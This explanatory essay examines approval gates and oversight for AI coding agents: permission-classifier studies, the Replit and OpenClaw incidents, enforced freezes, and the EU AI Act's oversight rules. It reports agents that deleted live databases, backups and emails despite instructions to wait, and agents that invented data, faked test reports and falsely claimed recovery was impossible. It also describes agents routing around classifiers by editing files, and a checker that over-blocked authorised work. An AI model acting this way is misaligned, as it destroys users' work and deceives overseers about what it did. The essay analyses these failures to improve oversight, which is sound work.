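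*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

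The reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of artificial examples of overeager behaviour. Anthropic's classifier blocked 83% of the real examples it was tested on, but the tests are too different to show which system is better. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security and never checks what the agent does inside the sandbox.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that receives the agent's messages and relevant tool results as well as the user's messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up, so it could find out who owns job 123 before approving the cancellation. But this access also exposes it to persuasive text from the agent and hostile text from elsewhere, which Anthropic's design keeps out.

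Auto-review stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a recently denied action, but the approval covers only that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry too, and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

OpenAI has built a similar system for Codex but, unlike Anthropic, makes the user the default reviewer. In September 2026, OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, still recommended starting with "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and desktop app users had to enable Auto-review in the settings.

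### Independent tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) was the first independent evaluation of auto mode. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the exact targets often weren't, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". The system also contained similar jobs that the agent was not supposed to touch.

Auto mode allowed 115 of the agent's 142 unauthorised actions, a false-negative rate of 81%, and blocked about 20% of the authorised ones. The 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's false-negative rate of 17%, because Anthropic collected mistakes from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

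Part of the problem was that 36.8% of actions never reached the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs. The file was in the project folder, so the edit ran without a check. Few companies keep their list of live jobs there, so the test probably exaggerates how often this happens. But the classifier also missed 70% of the unauthorised actions that it did check.

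Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, investigated why this happens. In November they published results for Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same 128 tasks. They then resubmitted the same actions to the checkers, first with the user's original request and then with a sentence stating exactly what the agent was allowed to change. The table shows the share of unauthorised actions each product approved.

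| Product | During the tasks | Checked again, original request | Checked again, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 80% | 20% |

Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared in neither the user's request nor the results of earlier tool calls. For example, the correct answer allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit, so no classifier could have inferred it with certainty. Once the request included the limits, the products also blocked far fewer authorised actions, between 2% and 3%.

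Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When the researchers reran all the tasks with the extra sentence, none of the three agents proposed an unauthorised action. Claude Code reached the correct final result in 94% of the tasks, up from 25%.

Using a stronger model as the checker didn't reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses appeared to fall from ten to one, but only because the model refused to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code counts as a block. In another set of tasks, the number of authorised actions wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

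The study is also relevant to Anthropic's decision to leave out tool results. In a separate test with several models, adding the results reduced misses from 9% to 2% when the request stated the limits, but didn't reduce them overall when the request was vague. A classifier can't apply a rule such as "only my own jobs" unless it can find out who owns each job.

The benchmark is deliberately ambiguous, and Claude Code's figures come from only 24 unauthorised actions. The extra sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, while real users' instructions often aren't. The results show what a classifier can do when it has the right information, but they don't measure how often it will have that information.

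A command's text also may not show what the command will do. `make clean` usually deletes temporary files, but its effect depends on a file in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which it deletes temporary files in one project and all the source code in another. The paper's system, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox and gives a model a summary of what changed. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the earlier state.

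In tests where a harmless-looking command had hidden effects, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with six existing systems. One of the six was auto mode, but Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the result doesn't measure the version that Anthropic's customers use. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the computer, such as an email or a payment. Claude Code has added a limited check of this kind. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it checks whether there is any and tells the classifier.

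### Keeping people on high-stakes changes

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. People added little to the classifier in the experiment with paid testers, but a company can limit approval requests to the few commands that could do serious damage.

If an agent attempts ten disastrous changes over several years and the classifier misses 17% of them, 1.7 would get through on average. A reviewer who caught 5% of the misses, as the testers did, would reduce this to about 1.6, too small a reduction to justify the effort. A reviewer who caught half would reduce it to 0.85. The value of the human gate therefore depends almost entirely on the reviewer's attention, and none of these studies measured how carefully people review rare requests about their own systems.

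The better reason to involve people is that they know what they want. The classifier's worst mistakes were about consent, and Yang and colleagues got their largest improvement by supplying limits that the user had left out. A person can state these limits at the start, in the request or when approving a plan. Yang and colleagues recommend that systems ask for clarification when the limits are unclear, but they didn't test how many questions this would require. Auto mode, by contrast, encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions unless the user's prompt specifically calls for them.

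At the end of November 2026, auto mode was the default for companies too. In August it had been optional for Enterprise customers and those using Claude through a cloud provider. From version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, interactive sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan and provider. There are two main exceptions:

- **Health data.** Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, start in Manual mode.
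- **Unattended runs.** These also start in Manual mode. With nobody to ask, Claude Code refuses any call that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it.

Administrators can choose another default or turn auto mode off. They can also add "ask" rules for particular commands, such as the one that updates a live website, so that Claude Code waits for a person's approval even in auto mode. These rules match the command as written, so the same action written as a different command may go to the classifier instead.

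A user can also tell the agent to "wait until I review before deploying". The classifier treats this as a reason to block deployment until the user lifts the restriction, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that the condition has been met. The classifier looks for the instruction in the conversation before each decision, because Claude Code doesn't store it as a rule. The restriction may therefore be lost if the software shortens a long conversation and removes that message. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule.

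## Agents that acted despite an instruction to wait: the Replit case

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after its user, Jason Lemkin, had told it to change nothing without permission. Replit's service builds apps from descriptions in everyday language, a practice called vibe coding. Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies.

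### Nine days in July

Lemkin was enthusiastic at first. On 12 July he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours, and by 17 July he had run up more than $600 in charges beyond his $25 monthly plan, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Then he found that the agent had been covering up bugs with invented data and false test reports.

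Lemkin had told the agent to wait in at least two ways. The project's standing instructions, in a file called replit.md, were to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports from his screenshots. He had also declared a "code and action freeze", Fortune (2025) reports. A code freeze is a period when a team stops changing a program, often just before a release. SaaStr, in its own account, counts eleven warnings about the freeze in capital letters. The Register reports the same number from a video in which Lemkin also described a database of 4,000 fictional people, so its report is less clear about which instruction he had repeated.

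On 18 July, Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the entire database. The agent later wrote that the database had appeared empty and that it had run `npm run db:push` without asking. This command runs a script saved in the project, and a script with that name usually changes a database's structure to match the program. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

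When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had "panicked" and had "destroyed months of work in seconds", though he had been working for only nine days. It also told him that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible, but on 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. Neon, which hosted databases for Replit at the time, explains that Replit can restore a database to an exact earlier moment. Lemkin later said that the records were real but the app was only a demo, and that he had lost about 100 hours of work.

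He kept using the service. On 20 July he tried another freeze and posted that in apps like Replit, "There is no way to enforce a code freeze". By his account, the agent broke the new freeze seconds later.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion that day. In a post quoted by NDTV, he called it "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

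The deletion is well established, but the exact wording of the freeze is not. The Stack, a technology news site, notes that Lemkin did not publish his precise prompts or the full sequence of events. It also suggests he should have read the manual, which described the rollback feature. Doing so would have spared him some anxiety about the data but wouldn't have stopped the agent from deleting it.

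### A freeze made of words

A week before the deletion, Replit (2025) described replit.md as a file that helps the agent understand a project's preferences, coding style and architecture, not as a way to block the agent's actions. Like the file, the freeze was only text for the model to read. The software ran the command because nothing outside the model was checking whether the project was frozen, and repeating the instruction eleven times did not add such a check.

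The agent's "panic" explains very little about why it ran the command. The model wrote that word afterwards, in reply to an angry user, and other statements it made about the incident were false. An empty database looks like an emergency, so the command may have been an attempt to repair it, but the agent's apology is not enough to establish this.

### An instruction that disappeared

The Replit agent could still describe the rule it had broken. In February 2026, another agent acted after software had apparently removed the instruction to wait from the text it was working with.

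Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw to sort her email. She asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox.

According to LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error*, the failure happened during compaction, when the software replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary. The summary can leave out an instruction to wait, which can also happen in Claude Code's auto mode.

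Yue's weeks of testing could not have revealed this problem if the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. The tests showed that the agent would obey an instruction it had, but not whether it would keep that instruction after compaction. A better test would make the conversation long enough to trigger compaction, then check whether the agent still waited.

Yue also had trouble stopping the agent. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she ordered it to stop by instant message while the deletions continued. She couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. Her messages went to the model, but she needed a control that stopped the software from executing the model's tool calls. All of these reports, including Fortune's (2026), rely on Yue's own posts, as does the explanation about compaction.

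### The same freeze in code

To enforce Lemkin's freeze, Replit's software would have had to store it as a setting outside the conversation and apply it to every way the agent could make changes. The table compares how a freeze stated only in the conversation and a freeze enforced by the software would work in the same situations.

| Event | Freeze in words | Freeze in code |
|---|---|---|
| Lemkin declares a freeze | The model receives another message | The software gives the agent a login that can only read the database |
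| The database appears empty | The model may decide to repair it | The same |
| The agent runs `npm run db:push` | The records disappear | The database refuses the change and returns an error |
| The agent wants to try again | It can run another command | It can only submit a request for Lemkin to approve |
| The software shortens the conversation | The freeze may vanish | The freeze stays in place |

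Replit uses the PostgreSQL database system, in which the login that creates a table owns it and can delete the whole table even without permission to delete individual rows. If an agent built the app, its login probably owns the tables, so during a freeze the agent would need a different login that owns no tables. The live app must keep its own login so that customers can still save data, and the agent must not be able to read that login's password.

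The software would also have to block publishing and make the program's files read-only, though the agent could still work on a separate copy. Replit now offers something similar for background tasks. Each task runs in its own copy of the project, and Replit says the main version doesn't change until the user applies the work.

Even under an enforced freeze, the agent could still have written false test reports and told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, because neither requires changing the database. Lemkin believed the agent about the rollback, so he might well have approved the command if the agent had reported an empty database and asked to run a script to repair it. A preview showing that the script would delete 1,206 executive records would have given him a much better chance of refusing.

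Freezing the database login also leaves the agent other ways to delete data. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a founder who posts as lifeof_jer described a 2026 incident in which an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single call to the company that hosted the database. A read-only database login would not have stopped this, because the call went to the hosting company. The freeze would have to cover the hosting account as well, and the backups would be safer in an account the agent can't reach.

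### What Replit changed

Masad announced several changes after the deletion, and Replit introduced them over the following weeks.

| Change | Effect | Would it have saved Lemkin's data? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases for development and production | The agent experiments on one database while customers use the other | Yes, if the agent could change only the development database |
| Access to Replit's documentation, from 1 August 2025 | The agent can look up features such as rollback | No, but it might have prevented the false claim about recovery |
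| Plan mode, from 5 September 2025 | The user can discuss ideas with the agent without changing code or data | Only while Lemkin was using it |

Separating the databases was the most important change, because Replit had been using one database for previews, testing and live data. SaaStr accepts some blame for not realising this. The separation doesn't depend on anyone declaring a freeze or on the model following one. Replit now says its agent cannot modify the production database. When the agent needs live data, it reads a copy it can't change.

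The agent can still affect production indirectly. If it removes a table from the development database, Replit will remove the same table from production when the user next publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could delete data, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval. For this approval gate to work, the user has to understand the question. For example, if someone renames a table and doesn't confirm the new name when Replit asks, Replit deletes the data in it. Some apps also connect to an outside database with a password the user has added. Replit's restriction covers the production database it manages, so an agent with that password might be able to change the outside one.

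Replit launched Plan mode about seven weeks after the deletion. According to Replit's *Plan Mode*, the agent began building only after the user clicked "Start building". SaaStr welcomed the idea but doubted that it would enforce a freeze, since a user also needs protection while the agent is building. Replit has since removed the Plan mode switch and now tells users to ask for a plan in plain language and to "say explicitly" when they want no changes. This is more convenient, and the production database is still protected. But a user who wants the agent to leave the code alone while they talk is again relying on an instruction, as Lemkin was.

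### What an override rule must state

A freeze that nobody can lift will cause trouble the first time a live app needs an urgent repair. SaaStr concluded that agents should have no direct access to production without "explicit, temporary authorization" and a full record. An override rule turns that principle into something software can check. For a database under a freeze, one override might look like this:

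```
Frozen:     all changes to the production database
Lifted by:  the owner, signed in outside the chat
For:        update 14, exactly as previewed
Until:      the update finishes, or 18:00 at the latest
Record:     who, when, preview, command and result
```

The rule has to name the people or roles who may lift a pause, and the software has to check their identity somewhere the agent can't write. The pause must also last until one of them lifts it. In Yue's case, the pause ended when the message was lost, though nobody had decided to let the agent proceed. Starting a pause should be easier than ending one, so a company might let any employee freeze the database from a phone but allow only the owner or a deputy to unfreeze it. The deputy matters in an emergency, and the company systems described earlier mostly leave emergency planning to their customers.

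An override of an instruction to wait should name the exact action and its target. "Fix the database" is too vague to count as permission to replace it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone had approved. The effect of a script such as `db:push` depends on the project's files, as with `make clean`, so the approval should also cover the script's contents and the changes in the preview.

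An exception to the freeze should end automatically when the permitted action finishes or the time limit expires. If the owner has to remember to turn the freeze back on, one urgent repair could leave the database unprotected for weeks. The software also needs a rule for an action still running at the time limit, since stopping a database update halfway can do more damage than letting it finish.

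The software should write the record of an agent's actions, because the agent's own account may be wrong. Much of the public evidence about Lemkin's database consists of messages from the agent that deleted it. The record should also include refused attempts, since repeated denials are one of the signs of trouble that trip the Kubernetes circuit breaker. In September 2026, Replit expanded its audit logs for large companies to cover more than 65 additional kinds of event, including some agent activity, according to Releasebot's *Replit Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

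These four questions also help judge standing approvals. In October 2026, Replit introduced a monitoring agent that can investigate faults in a live app, then write and test a fix. Normally the user reviews and publishes the fix, but an experimental setting called Auto-republish lets the agent publish fixes that pass its tests. The user decides whether to turn this on, so it is clear who gives permission. However, the permission covers fixes the user hasn't seen, and the agent helps decide which of them qualify. A user could limit the risk by turning the setting on for a single night and reading the record in the morning.

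## What the law requires of human oversight: the EU AI Act

From 2 December 2027, the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act will require companies that sell or use certain AI systems in the EU to make sure that people can oversee those systems. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, and most AI agents will never fall under the oversight duty. Companies or users chose to set up the approval gates described so far, whereas a company that breaks the Act can be fined.

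### Which agents the Act covers

The oversight duty in Article 14 applies only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, credit, law enforcement and border control. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes the list of uses as exhaustive. The list includes neither refunding customers nor ordinary programming, so the duty probably would not have applied to Replit's agent when it deleted Lemkin's database.

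General-purpose agents are harder to classify. If a maker presents its agent as suitable for all kinds of work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the agent as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests the agent is suitable for them. A company that gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk purpose can take on the maker's legal duties.

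Screening job applicants clearly falls in the high-risk category. Suppose the lamp shop advertises for a warehouse manager and 400 people apply. An agent reads the applications, scores them, invites the top ten to an interview and rejects the other 390. The agent would still be high-risk if a recruiter had to approve the shortlist. The Commission gives the example of a ranking tool that recruiters are free to override, which is still high-risk because its scores are the main basis for their decisions.

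Splitting the work among several agents doesn't exempt it either. An agent that only converts applications to a standard file format could be exempt, because that is a preparatory task. But if it works with a second agent that scores applicants and a third that emails them, the Commission would assess all three as one system.

### What Article 14 requires

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. Here the provider is the software company that sells the screening agent, and the deployer is the shop. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as amended in July 2026, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify safeguards for the deployer to put in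 place.

The people who oversee the system must be able to do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column applies each one to the shop.

| Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to | In the shop, the recruiter might need |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong | A warning that the agent scores unusual careers poorly |
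| Stay aware of automation bias | Training, and a reminder that a high score can be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what separates a score of 62 from one of 70 |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to move any applicant back onto the shortlist |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | A control that stops all emails and keeps every application |

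Nothing in this list requires a person to approve an action before it happens. Article 14 requires this only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is a legal version of the two-person rule, and "separately" suggests that the second person shouldn't simply countersign the first one's answer.

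The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A police force could therefore be free to act on a match that one officer, or no one, has checked, while a football stadium would need two people to check it.

### What the deploying company must do

A well-designed system is of little use if the shop assigns nobody suitable to oversee it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who needs a manager's permission to reinstate a rejected applicant arguably lacks the authority, and one who has an hour to check 390 rejections arguably lacks the support.

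The shop must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. It must keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months, and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative.

Article 26 also requires the shop to suspend use of the system, and to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, if the shop has reason to think that the system may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. For example, the shop might discover that the agent scores women lower than equally qualified men. The article doesn't say who may end the suspension or what they must check first, so the shop would need to write its own rule for ending it.

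### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reports that this amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The lawmakers delayed the duties because technical standards and guidance were late and countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

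The duties will apply to a system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The date that matters is when the provider first sold that type and model, so a provider that sells one copy of the screening agent in November 2027 can still sell the same design in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. Public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but private employers have none.

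The exemption may be less useful for agents than for other software, because agent makers often replace the underlying model. A new model that ranks applicants differently could well count as a significant change.

### Would an approval button be enough?

Suppose the screening agent finishes its ranking and shows the recruiter the message "Reject 390 applicants? Approve / Cancel." The agent waits for an answer, so this is a working approval gate. The recruiter can refuse the whole batch but can't see why anyone scored badly or keep one applicant while rejecting the rest. The button therefore gives the recruiter only part of one of the five abilities in Article 14. To come closer to providing all five, the screen would need to show the reasons for each score and let the recruiter open any application and change individual results.

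A stop control covers another of the five, but what counts as a "safe state" has to be worked out for the task. If the recruiter presses stop after 150 rejection emails have gone out, the agent should send no more, keep the remaining 240 applications and record who has already received an answer. The control must also act on the software itself, unlike Yue's messages to OpenClaw. Even a perfect stop control doesn't help if nobody notices that the ranking is biased.

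The word "reverse" in Article 14 gives some support to later review, since it implies that an output can already have taken effect. A recruiter who checks the system's rejections the next morning can still invite someone to an interview, but six months later the job will have been filled. Article 14 requires oversight while the system is in use, so an annual audit alone would probably not be enough.

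The most defensible design would combine a gate before the rejections go out, a control that stops the emails, and regular checks of a sample of past decisions. The shop would also have to consider the General Data Protection Regulation, another EU law, which restricts important decisions about people that software makes without human involvement.

### What remains unsettled

No court has ruled on these oversight requirements, and there is still no official guidance on Article 14. The Commission's non-binding draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for those systems. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission has promised the final classification guidelines by the end of 2026.

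Companies are also waiting for harmonised standards, which will turn the Act's general wording into technical guidance that engineers can follow. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to ensure that the organisations writing these standards work more openly (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The standards matter for approval gates because they could specify what a reviewer must be shown or how a provider should test the reviewer's performance.

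"Effectively" is the hardest word in Article 14 to define. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily cover effective oversight, which depends partly on what overseers understand and how aware they are of their own bias. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but needs an experiment to find out whether a recruiter relies too heavily on the scores. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

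### Singapore's framework

Singapore has published much more specific advice on approval gates, but it is voluntary. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a government press release from January, describes the framework as guidance that recommends measures. The current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, creates no legal duties of its own, although existing laws still apply to companies that use agents.

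The framework recommends that a person approve four kinds of action:

- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments.
- **Unusual behaviour**, such as opening a database that has nothing to do with the agent's work.
- **Actions the user has chosen**, such as purchases above a certain amount.

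Unlike the EU's list of uses, these categories would cover the shop's refund agent. Read literally, the second would require approval for a $40 refund, since a refund is a payment. But elsewhere the framework describes requiring approval only for payments above a set amount, so the shop could reasonably keep its $100 limit.

IMDA also advises on matters the EU has so far left open. It says approval requests should be short and state the risk, and reviewers of high-risk actions may have to write down their reasons. If the reviewer is unreachable, the action should not run. IMDA also says companies should track how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they answer, because a low rejection rate or very fast answers may be signs of rubber-stamping.

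One of the framework's case studies, on the recruitment software company X0PA, is close to the shop's situation. X0PA keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection. Recruiters can see the reasons for each ranking and override it, and their training covers cases the agents handle badly, such as unconventional careers and applicants with little recorded history. As described, this matches much of Article 14, but the case study doesn't report how often recruiters disagree with the agents, or whether they are right when they do.

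### Green's objection

Ben Green argues that laws of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found two flaws. First, according to the available evidence, people can't do what the policies ask of them. Second, the policies therefore create a false sense of security. If everyone assumes that a person will catch the mistakes, a government can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm without dealing with its faults, and agencies and vendors can avoid responsibility for the harm.

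The same could happen in the shop. Reading 390 rejected applications for three minutes each would take the recruiter nearly 20 hours, probably more time than the agent would save. At ten seconds each, the recruiter would finish in 65 minutes but could catch only the most obvious errors. If a rejected applicant complained, the provider could say the recruiter had made the decision, and the shop could blame the recruiter for approving it.

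Two recruitment experiments from 2025 support the first part of Green's argument. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Improving the system did more than adding human oversight, since participants' choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, although their own prejudices still had an effect.

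In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between job applicants, with and without simulated AI recommendations. People chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the AI favoured one group, they also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made people 13% more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job, but most of the problem remained.

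Anthropic's 2026 experiment, in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, offers similar evidence about coding agents. None of these studies measured oversight under Article 14, which no company has had to follow yet.

### The best reply to Green

Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee effectively, so a token reviewer isn't enough. If recruiters using the screening agent miss most of its errors, Green's evidence suggests that the provider has broken the law. Even with human oversight, the Act still requires the provider to manage the system's risks and make it accurate, and adding a person doesn't take the agent out of the high-risk category. This answers much of Green's second point, because a company can't use the recruiter as an excuse for selling a faulty system.

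People also contribute knowledge whose value may not show up in error rates on standard cases. A recruiter may know that a gap in someone's career was parental leave, or that a small firm the agent has no data on is the best in the trade.

The reply depends on someone checking whether the oversight works, and for most systems that will be the provider. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems fall within the amended Act's categories for outside assessors. The maker of a hiring tool will therefore assess its own product, although the authorities can investigate it later. If its assessment shows only that the screen has an override button and the manual has a page on automation bias, Green's criticism will be right.

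Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it and show that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. Public approval doesn't apply to a private employer, but the employer could easily produce the evidence. For example, the provider could place 20 strong applications near the bottom of the ranking and count how many the recruiters select anyway. This test would be more informative than the rejection rates that Singapore recommends tracking, since a low rate may just mean that the agent makes few errors. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require such a test, but the Commission's coming guidelines could.
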